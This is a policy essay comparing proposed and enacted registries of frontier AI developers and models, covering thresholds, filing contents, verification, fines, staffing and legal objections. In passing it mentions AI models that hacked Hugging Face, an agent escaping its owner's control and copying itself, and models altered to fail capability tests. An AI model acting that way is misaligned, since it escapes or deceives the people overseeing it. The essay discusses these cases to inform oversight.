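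Banks offer a partial model. American banks keep records on their customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. A bank can be punished for missing a suspicious payment but is seldom punished for reporting a harmless one, so banks report a lot. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. AI companies under the same duty would probably report a lot too, and their reports could include pieces of people's conversations.

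A government can learn who has the most dangerous models with much less intrusion on privacy. By June, about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing or been invited to. A list of their names, with the model each could use and the date its access began, would contain almost no personal information. With such a list, officials would have seen in April that CISA was not on it. For models on general sale, developers could report the number of customers by country and type, and keep the customers' identities in their own records. Investigators who suspected a particular customer could then seek a court order.

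Under this arrangement, no government office would have the records to notice when a fraud network banned by one developer moved to another. Developers could catch some of these networks by sharing details of the accounts they had closed, but every developer might then refuse a customer whom one of them had banned by mistake.

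## How a registry would work

A dated list of the organisations that had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April would have been a very small registry of users. Most proposals for AI registries would instead require companies that train frontier models to register themselves, their models or both with governments.

Governments already keep registries of cars, pesticides, medical devices and companies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, traces the practice back to early states, which mapped land and required people to take surnames so that officials knew whom to tax. Hadfield uses the scholar James Scott's term "legibility" for what governments gain from these records, and argues that frontier models lack it because companies build them in private.

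### Three proposals, a law and a bill

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped write all three of the main proposals. The first was *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a short essay published in July 2023. It proposed that countries set up registries, starting with models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then four months old. Developers would have to confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. Governments would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

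The essay suggested that the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the American registry, perhaps starting under existing laws such as export controls. It also said registration would separate responsible companies from the rest, since anyone who refused to file would deserve a closer look. That works only if officials have another way to learn of unregistered models.

In 2024 McKernon, Hadfield and others expanded the essay into a full design with numerical thresholds and a long list of what each entry should contain. Hadfield's 2026 paper returns to the simpler plan and adds a way to switch a model off.

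New York has enacted a much more limited register. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened an online portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a new unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

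The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create a similar register. The bill has five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). H.R. 9925 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

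The register takes up only section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the government would learn much more from the rest of the bill. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. All frontier developers would have to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which California's SB 53 does not require. A company that gave a model to selected customers in confidence for security reasons could delay its public report, but would have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time those customers got the model.

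The bill would also override state rules on the same subjects. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (U.S. House of Representatives) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so New York's register could be short-lived.

### Companies, models or agents

New York and the FRONTIER Act register companies. That keeps the register short and gives officials a name and address to send demands to. But a company's entry doesn't show how many frontier models it has.

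McKernon and colleagues propose a registry of models, which would need a rule for what counts as a separate model. The name GPT-3 covered eight models of different sizes when OpenAI published it, and at least 50 by 2024. Filing a full entry for each would waste everyone's time. The proposal borrows a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a company register several strengths of the same medicine together. A developer could group similar models into a "family" and describe the most capable one. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would report just its name.

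A developer could exploit this rule by enlarging a model in small steps. Five versions, each 15% larger than the last, would double its size without requiring a full entry. Developers would have to check their entries twice a year, which should catch some of these cases. After two years, a new model would have to be registered under a new family.

Other proposals would register AI agents. An agent might work unsupervised for days, signing contracts, hiring people and setting prices, and Hadfield points out that anyone it harmed would need to know whom to sue. A public register could link each agent to a responsible person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each agent when it is created, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. The online publication AI Frontiers includes agent IDs among proposals informed by an August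 2026 workshop that Hadfield co-hosted.

A registry of AI agents would help a court decide who should pay for damage an agent causes. It would reveal little about who trains frontier models, since many thousands of agents can run on the same model. An agent that had escaped its owner's control would also be unlikely to register its copies.

### What triggers the duty

The designs differ most in what makes a developer register.

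| Design | When a developer must register |
|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Its model is slightly beyond GPT-4, judged by size and abilities |
| McKernon and colleagues | Its model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or at least 10^14 tokens of training data, or has at least 10^12 active parameters, or used at least 10^23 FLOP and has a link to a high-risk field |
| New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* | It has begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
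| FRONTIER Act | It has begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and over the previous 36 months it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development |

McKernon and colleagues chose thresholds that no model released before 2024 had reached. A model would often meet the compute condition before the other three. By the usual formula, a model with 10^12 active parameters passes 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The token condition matters more for small models. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10^14 tokens would use only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but would still have to be registered.

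Compute is a weak guide to what a finished model can do, partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed halves every eight to nine months. If that rate has held, a developer in December 2026 could use about 10^25 FLOP, well below New York's threshold, to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2024.

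Further training can also change a model greatly with little compute. OpenAI used a relatively small amount to turn GPT-3, which completed text, into ChatGPT, which holds a conversation. New York and the FRONTIER Act count this compute towards the total, but such a small addition seldom pushes a model over a threshold, even when it changes the model's behaviour completely.

Smaller specialised models are the hardest to catch with a compute threshold. A model trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen even if training it took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a chatbot, so McKernon and colleagues set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models linked to nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, hacking, or AI that copies or improves itself. A hundred chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days, and many universities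 and start-ups could afford such a training run.

The lower threshold could also cover far too many models. A model qualifies if its training data is mainly about one of these fields, or if tests show that it lowers the barrier to causing harm in one. A general model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. If it made hacking even slightly easier for a beginner, its developer might have to register it, and many ordinary models could now fit that description.

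Hadfield's paper answers critics of compute thresholds by arguing that the threshold should be set where the government's knowledge runs out, which need not be where danger begins. Officials would move it as they learned more. This argument works well for a register that only collects information, because missing a model leaves the government no worse off than before. It works less well in New York and in the FRONTIER Act, where the same threshold also determines who must report incidents.

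McKernon and colleagues would adjust the thresholds continually and eventually replace them with tests of models' abilities. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. When officials review the thresholds, they would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are the best reason to lower a compute threshold.

The bill's spending threshold is more useful. It counts money that a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, securing or evaluating AI, so a developer that trains more efficiently does not automatically fall below it. Auditors can check the spending against the company's accounts. The threshold also covers young companies better than New York's revenue test does. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million in revenue over three years would have to register under the bill, but not in New York.

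The spending test, though, applies only to companies that have begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the weaknesses of compute as a measure remain. A start-up that had spent the same $2 billion but earned only $40 million would still not be covered. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation avoids this last problem by setting no minimum revenue.

A threshold based only on spending would include companies that train very efficiently, but also some that spend heavily on other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars. It would still miss a cheap biology model. To cover both large developers and dangerous specialised models, a registry would need at least two triggers.

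### When a company files

Under the 2024 design, developers would register a model before the public could use it. Regulators in other industries often require earlier registration. Companies must register a drug before clinical trials, a pesticide before manufacturing it, and a nuclear plant from the design stage onwards.

A model can also do harm before release, if someone steals its weights or it escapes from a test. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this and think governments should eventually track models during development. They chose the later date because developers cannot report an unfinished model's final compute or test results, and many experimental models are never released.

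Those are good reasons not to demand a full entry early, but a developer could send a short notice before training and complete the entry before release. The US Commerce Department proposed this kind of early notice in 2024, and the EU now requires it for models intended for its market. The case for waiting until release is also weaker now, because one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

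New York and the FRONTIER Act both forbid a large developer even to develop a frontier model without a current filing. But the FRONTIER Act gives a company 90 days to file after it first qualifies as a large developer, and the company could finish a training run in that time. Both require a company to renew its filing when a frontier model changes owner, but neither requires anything new when a company that has already filed starts training another model.

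### What an entry contains

The 2024 design and the two official registers ask for very different things.

| Information | McKernon and colleagues | New York | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name and main address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other offices | No | Those in New York | Those in the United States |
| People to contact | Yes | Three | Three |
| Owners | Optional | Yes | Yes |
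| Names of models | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute, parameters and amount of data | Yes | No | No |
| Results of the developer's own tests | Yes | No | No |
| Protection of the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Start of each training run | No | No | No |
| Users | Major clients, optional | No | No |

New York and the FRONTIER Act register companies and their owners. Both would require a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would list only owners of 50% or more, presumably because American securities rules already make large shareholders disclose their stakes. Officials could use these lists to spot a foreign government's fund among a developer's owners, but not to learn which models the developer had trained.

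New York's law lets the new office decide what else a filing must contain, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the regulator may consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably add model names and training compute without a new law.

McKernon and colleagues want developers to report compute and parameter counts to within 10%, and amounts of data to within 5%. A developer would also outline the model's design, state the total capacity of the computing clusters it used, name any cloud provider and describe how it watches for problems after release. It would not have to run any new tests for the registry. This limits the work, but a developer that tests little would have little to disclose. McKernon and colleagues would require standard tests later, when better ones exist.

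A developer that already writes system cards has done much of the work for a long entry, and it needs to know its compute to plan a training run. This weakens the usual objection that long entries take time away from research. Hadfield adds that companies building something so new should keep this information in order anyway. The burden grows when several governments want the same facts in different formats, so McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries adopt common standards and accept one another's registrations.

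Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Under the 2024 design, an expert should be able to tell from an entry how a model differs from similar ones, but not how to copy it. Developers would state the types of training data, such as text or genetic data, but not where the data came from or who holds the copyright. McKernon and colleagues feared that asking about sources would provoke a long fight and delay the registry. Hadfield's 2026 paper proposes asking for the sources. Officials could learn more that way, but companies facing copyright cases would probably resist.

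Governments have also lost important secrets. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. For this reason, McKernon and colleagues would not collect the locations of data centres. But they would collect descriptions of how each company protects its weights, and those descriptions might be even more useful to a thief. A registry could reduce this risk by recording only the result of an outside security audit and leaving the details with the company.

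### Updates and confidentiality

Under the 2024 design, a developer would confirm or correct its entry twice a year. The FRONTIER Act would require renewal every year and New York requires it every two years, in both cases sooner if something important changes. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would put constant pressure on developers without revealing much more about safety. Two years is fine for names and addresses, which change slowly, but would be much too long for a register of models.

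All three proposals would keep most of the information confidential. Under the 2024 design, the public could search for a model and learn only whether its developer had registered it. The FRONTIER Act would publish a list of the companies that had filed, without their contact details. Publishing names puts almost no burden on companies and lets outsiders notice if a company is missing.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials are using the information well. Hadfield compares the registry to tax records, which governments use without publishing them, and suggests that separate laws could require public transparency. Confidentiality is reasonable for trade secrets, but the case for it is less convincing for basic facts, such as how many models a registry contains, which an office could publish without harming anyone.

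Officials would also learn more by running the registry themselves. McKernon and colleagues warn against handing the work to outside companies and cite Boeing, where investigators found shortcomings in how the company certified its own aircraft. Hadfield hopes the registry's staff would become the core of any future AI regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. States might also share what they collect. Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. The platform could presumably carry registry entries as well.

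### Fines and customers

A developer that failed to register under the FRONTIER Act would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. New York's penalty is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki, or $365,000 a year. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a full year of the New York penalty would be less than 0.1% of revenue.

Both texts also contain larger penalties. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to submit a required document, and up to $3 million for later violations. The federal bill allows up to $1 million a day for violating section 4, which includes the register. A court might have to decide whether the smaller, more specific penalty replaces the larger one.

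McKernon and colleagues prefer fines tied to annual turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small research team might have little effect on a large company. They do not set a percentage, but note that Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement in 2009, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, was 4.6% of its turnover.

All three proposals would also punish customers. The 2023 essay would have made it illegal for anyone to use an unregistered model, and the two later versions would require business customers to check that a model is registered. Similar checks already exist. Employers have to confirm that new staff may work in the country, and pharmacies have to confirm that a prescription comes from a licensed doctor. A developer that skipped registration would lose its customers even if no official noticed. The threat of losing customers would also work on foreign developers, which might ignore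 a fine but would want to keep selling in the country.

The government would give each registered model an identifier and a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock icon in a web browser. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check the certificate every time it calls the model. McKernon and colleagues would give customers six to twelve months to prepare and would focus enforcement on businesses, because prosecuting every person who used a chatbot would waste money.

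A customer cannot easily tell whether an unregistered model should be registered, because outsiders can rarely measure a closed model's training compute. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing in contracts with large clients that a model is registered or does not need to be. A business that downloads an open-weight model may have no such contract, and Hadfield leaves open whether it should have to check before using the model internally. A developer that keeps a model for its own use has no customers to enforce the rule.

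Hadfield's most controversial idea is to use registration as an "off-switch". If one developer found a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, officials could suspend a model's registration, and its customers would have to stop using it. This would let the government act quickly, even against a developer abroad. But if officials can suspend a company's registration, the company needs their continuing approval, which makes registration much more like a licence. The paper does not explain who would make the decision or how a company could appeal.

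The FRONTIER Act's register would give officials no express power to refuse or suspend a company's filing. A separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Anthropic had none of these guarantees when Commerce used an export-control order to force Fable 5 offline in June 2026, though it is unclear whether the bill would limit such orders.

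### Drug factories and dangerous pathogens

Companies that make, repackage or relabel drugs must register each establishment with the FDA and list its products and activities. New York's disclosure statement similarly identifies the company and its offices, but it doesn't list products. The FDA uses separate systems to collect reports of side effects and approve new drugs. The register makes the side-effect reports more useful because officials can use it to trace a bad batch to a factory.

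The US Federal Select Agent Program covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, name a responsible contact, list the agents it will handle and the people who will have access to them, and describe its safety and security measures. Inspectors check this information, and the government does background checks on key people.

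None of the AI registries described here requires a list of people with access to the models. Hadfield and colleagues complained in 2023 that the public could not know "to whom those models may be made available", but the registry they proposed would not have collected this information. McKernon and colleagues come closest, suggesting that governments could check and record who has access to a model, as they do for pathogens, if it poses a significant risk of helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. However, they do not include this in the required registry entry.

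A laboratory can keep a pathogen in a locked freezer that only a few people may open, so the list of people with access is short. An equivalent list for a model on general sale would be enormous and intrusive. The comparison fits the model's weights much better, because a developer can limit how many people can copy them. It also fits the organisations in a restricted release such as Mythos Preview. An AI registry could borrow this part of the Select Agent Program by collecting only lists of the people who can copy the weights and the organisations given restricted access. McKernon and colleagues warn that people with access to a model could become targets if their names got out, so the list of people who can copy the weights would need especially strong protection.

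## Which gaps a registry would close

A company with an entry in New York's register could have a dozen frontier models that the entry does not mention. What officials learn from a registry depends on what it lists and when developers have to file. Three designs cover most of the possibilities:

- A company register lists each frontier developer with its address, owners and contacts.
- A model register has an entry for each frontier model, with its training compute and test results. The developer files it before the public can use the model.
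- A run-and-access register starts with a notice before each large training run. The developer updates it within days when training ends, when tests are complete, when staff start using the model and when an outside organisation gets access. It also lists everyone who can copy the weights.

New York has enacted a company register, and McKernon and colleagues designed a model register. No government has a run-and-access register, but there are precedents for its parts. The EU requires notice of large training runs, and American laboratories must list the people who have access to their dangerous pathogens.

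### Six cases

The table shows what officials would learn in six situations if the United States made one of these registers compulsory for anyone training a model above 10^26 FLOP.

| Case | Company register | Model register | Run-and-access register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run about to start | At most, that a new company has entered the field | Nothing | That the run is coming and how big it should be |
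| A model used only internally | Nothing | Nothing | That the model exists and staff are using it |
| A release to selected partners | Nothing | The model's details, if this counts as a release | The model's details and the partners' names |
| A foreign developer | Its name, if it does business in the country | The model's details, if it sells the model there | Both, and possibly any runs on American computers |
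| Stolen weights | Nothing | Nothing about the theft | Nothing about the theft, but who could have copied the weights |
| A false or incomplete filing | Wrong names and owners are easy to spot | Some false test results, after release | More inconsistencies, if anyone looks for them |

A developer joins the company register when it begins its first frontier model. It can then start more runs without filing anything, so officials know that it trains such models but not that a new one is coming. The model register lists a model only after training. Officials would learn of a run beforehand only through the run-and-access register, and a developer could try to avoid filing there by planning a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and passing the threshold later through reinforcement learning. A run register would need to count that later training, as the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives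 does, and require developers to file as soon as they expect to pass the threshold.

A developer could use an internal model for months to write code and help train its successor without the model appearing in either of the simpler registers. The run-and-access register would have listed the model before its training began. Officials would still need separate reports or the company's logs to learn what AI agents running on the model were doing inside the company.

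Whether a register would cover models shared only with selected partners depends on how the law defines "release". Mythos Preview went only to chosen organisations, so a register that required entries only at public release might never have included it. A law could count sharing a model with any outside organisation as a release, but an ordinary model entry would still not name the partners. The run-and-access register would name them, but not their employees or suppliers, so it would not have revealed the Discord group that used Mythos Preview without permission.

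All three designs are weak on foreign developers. A Chinese company with no American business has no reason to file and little to fear from a fine. A model register gives officials the most leverage over a foreign company that wants American customers, provided that business customers must check for an entry before they buy. But people can download open weights without buying anything. A run-and-access register could also cover foreign customers of American cloud companies, if those companies had to file when such a customer booked enough chips for a frontier run. Officials would not learn from any of these registers about a run on Chinese chips in Inner Mongolia.

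A registry cannot detect theft either, because the developer has to notice it first. The run-and-access register would help afterwards by giving investigators a dated list of the people who could have copied the weights. Officials could also look up the model's test results in the model register to see what the thief could now do.

Officials can check a company's name and owners against tax and securities records. If they publish the list, rivals and journalists will also notice who is missing. Once a model is on sale, officials can test some claims about its abilities, but not claims about its training compute. With a run-and-access register, they could compare the planned compute with the final figure and the number of chips. That register also has the most fields, and so the most that a company can get wrong.

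How much of this information would be new depends on the government. The European Commission already gets notice of large training runs for models intended for its market, so it would mainly learn about internal-only models and get the partner lists. The US government has no legal right to any of this information. Britain requires nothing now, so in theory it has the most to gain, but most frontier developers are based elsewhere. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

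### Checking what companies file

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work for AI. They think registration is best suited to filling gaps in what regulators know about an industry, and is most clearly useful when officials have a decision to make with the information. But they warn that registration is less simple than it looks, because making sure filings are accurate is costly. They have similar doubts about disclosure, since a rule may require facts that nobody can collect, and an agency needs expertise to verify the rest.

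Other registries have a mixed record. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation which found that sponsors had broken the reporting rules for almost 55% of the trials sampled. Late filing can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them. Hedge funds, however, misreported less after they had to register. Guha and colleagues suggest that registration might similarly push AI developers to build better internal controls.

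The easiest way to check a filing is to compare it with someone else's records. Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, but its cloud provider's invoices show 100,000 chips booked for 100 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, together they could do about 8.6 × 10^26 in that time. If the filing were correct, the run would have used about 10% of the chips' capacity, while large runs usually use 30–50%.

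The developer may have an innocent explanation, since companies use many of their chips for experiments. An official would have to know that there are logs showing which jobs ran on which chips, and ask for them. The check also depends on a law that makes cloud companies hand over the invoices. For developers that train on their own hardware, officials would have to rely on chip sales and electricity bills.

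Auditors can go further because they work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment from a government-licensed verification body.

Auditors need oversight too. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. It expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, but Guha and colleagues cite research showing that its inspections have improved audit quality. AI auditing is much younger than financial auditing and has fewer agreed standards to enforce.

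Government inspectors can check the most important claims themselves. Before approving a drug, the FDA may visit the factory to see whether the company makes the drug as the application describes. An AI inspector could compare a list of people who can copy the weights with the permissions on the company's computers. The European Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

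An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a model is missing from the registry. In California, most staff have legal protection only if they report a breach of the law. If the law required companies to declare training runs, leaving one out would be a breach, and staff who reported it would be protected.

### Who would read the filings

One official could keep the names and addresses in a company register up to date, even if it covered the 15 companies in the Commerce Department's highest estimate. If each company released four frontier models a year, a model register would receive 60 entries a year, or a little more than one a week. Several specialists could need days to read an entry properly, and much longer to check it.

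Guha and colleagues worried that regulators would get more filings than they could handle, because Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models at the time. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude nearly all of those models. A shortage of people who understand frontier training would probably limit a registry sooner than the volume of filings would. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, warns that gaps in tools and talent could make policies such as compulsory registration counterproductive.

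In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious source of expertise. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funds for the year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's budget was about one-eighth of AISI's, apparently without counting the loan. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

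A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

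CAISI, like AISI, lacks authority, and money would not change that. Its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, but no company or federal agency has to listen to them, according to Transformer. The Under Secretary in charge of the FRONTIER Act's register could draw on CAISI's expertise without a new agency. That may matter politically, because the White House's framework for AI legislation opposes creating one, according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Guha and colleagues also advise against a single AI "superregulator", partly because it could take scarce experts from agencies that already oversee AI in medicine or finance.

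The EU has the opposite problem, with strong powers and too few people. In July Fortune reported that the AI Office, which has about 140 staff, was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030. It predicts that a team of 36 will act mostly on complaints. Around August 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had €46.5 million, less than half of what AISI had started with, and that at least two of its staff had left for AISI that year.

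Any of these bodies would therefore struggle to verify a run-and-access register in full today. They could thoroughly check a few entries each year, picking some at random and others because the figures looked odd, so that any company that misreported would have at least some chance of being caught.

### Objections to any registry

Critics fear that registration will turn into licensing. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, cites China's filing system as a warning. Guha and colleagues describe registration as close to a "check-the-box activity", whereas a licence requires officials to review an application and decide. They admit the line is often blurry. American pesticide "registration", for example, involves a detailed government review of costs and benefits.

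A legislature can keep registration separate from licensing by making a filing valid when it arrives and giving the registry's staff no power to refuse or suspend it. Hadfield's proposed off-switch does not meet that standard. A later legislature could still add such a power, and an existing register would make that easier. But the United States came close to licensing in the summer of 2026 without any federal register. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A registration law would at least set out companies' obligations in advance.

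A government might also use a registry against companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that a government with the power to approve models would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by acting against Anthropic to punish it.

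The Pentagon did not need a registry to do that, so keeping officials ignorant protects companies poorly. But a hostile official could also use a run-and-access register to learn which customers to pressure or to leak a rival's release plans. The law could limit the use of filings to safety and security, require the same form from everyone and let companies challenge demands in court. It could also require officials to publish how many audits each company had faced, so that outsiders could see whether one company had received most of them. Courts work slowly, however, and a company can lose customers while it waits for a ruling.

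The registry would also attract spies, who could get many companies' secrets from one place. Unlike a company register, which contains almost nothing worth stealing, a register of training runs and access would show foreign intelligence services which employees to bribe or blackmail for the weights. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure method for submitting assessments and other sensitive information, but no method can guarantee that a government will keep that information safe.

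Officials could collect less information if each developer kept the list of people who can copy the weights on its own premises and regularly filed only a short code calculated from the list. If anyone changed the list later, it would no longer match the code, so investigators could tell after a theft whether the company had altered it. A spy who broke into the registry would find no names. The code would not show that the list was complete when the company made it, so inspectors would still need to check the list occasionally.

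False assurance is probably the most serious danger for a registry with few staff. Guha and colleagues note that US Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial recognition system out of a public inventory of its AI. Anyone who trusted the inventory would have concluded that the agency didn't use the system. A minister who sees 15 registered companies may similarly assume there are only 15. Officials could reduce this risk by marking which facts they had checked and which came only from the company.

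Companies may also change their behaviour to avoid registration. When the United States banned exports of the fastest chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. Developers could likewise keep their training just below a compute threshold, or subtly modify a model so that it fails a test of its abilities. Guha and colleagues add that regulators must judge whether such avoidance defeats the purpose of a rule or achieves it. Training a weaker model to avoid registration reduces the risk, but getting the same abilities from less compute only keeps the model off the registry.

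Guha and colleagues fear that registration could burden the independent and open-source researchers who supply much of what the public knows about large models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt almost all of them. A registry of AI uses instead of models could spread the burden much more widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

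### Free speech

American free-speech law limits both what the government can forbid people to say and what it can make them say. Most of the recent legal analysis concerns the first limit. Encode, for example, raises the concern that requiring approval before release could be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which a developer of encryption software challenged export licensing rules. A district court treated the software as speech, but Mark and Scher say the appeals court did not extend this to code written only for machines. They expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures, though they think Congress would have to pass a law to create one. If they are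 right, a registry that cannot block a release should be even safer from a First Amendment challenge.

The limit on compelled speech is a better argument against a registry. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let a state require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought this forced the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

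A company's name and training compute look much more like the facts in the first case, while a statement on whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks more like an opinion, especially if the company has to publish it. A registry would therefore be legally safest if it collected mainly facts and kept most of them confidential. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier AI registry, so this is a prediction based on cases about other industries.

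### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Guha and colleagues recommend incident reports and independent audits more strongly than registration. Others would spend the money on testing. Each of these can give a government information that a registry cannot.

Testing has the clearest advantage, because officials see for themselves what a model can do. They can find weaknesses that the developer missed, which no registry entry would reveal. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies kept out of the cards, but the difference suggests that a well-funded team of testers is worth having.

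Testers cannot examine a model they do not know about. With a list of frontier models, AISI or CAISI could see which ones developers had not offered for testing and ask why. Notice before a training run would also help them plan staffing. The list would help even if testing stayed voluntary, because officials would see when a developer refused.

Incident reports require few resources and can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to ask about on a form. Guha and colleagues think they need little technical capacity, which is an advantage for governments that don't have much. But the legal definition of an incident determines which events developers must report. California's did not require a report when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even without injury, and would probably have covered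 the hack.

A registry makes incident reports easier to use. If one hospital reports trouble with a chatbot and another with a coding tool, officials need to find out whether both run on the same model. Guha and colleagues compare registration to the structure of a database, because it lets officials connect different reports about one system. A list of models would also help officials interpret a lack of reports. If a company has ten models in use and has never reported an incident, an inspector may want to visit it before a company that reports often.

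Independent audits let a government verify companies' claims without hiring hundreds of specialists, but they are not ready yet. When OpenAI proposed a federal system in June 2026 that relied on outside assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what the system needed did not exist, including measurement methods and the assessors' institutions. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that private auditors take over gradually, with government approval, while the government keeps the power to act if they fail. Officials would need a register to know which companies must be audited, and the register would give auditors a dated statement to check.

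A registry could also make it harder for AI developers to hide disappointing results from safety tests, as it does in medicine, where researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers could register their safety tests in advance, with the data and measures they plan to use. If a developer declared 20 tests and published results for 17, officials would know to ask about the other three.

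These additions need not cost much. The Commerce Department expected its proposed quarterly reports to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, about a fifteenth of CAISI's funds for 2026. The government would have its own costs, and a full register of training runs and access would cost both sides more. A law requiring one would also be harder to pass, since CSIS finds that the more demanding American bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

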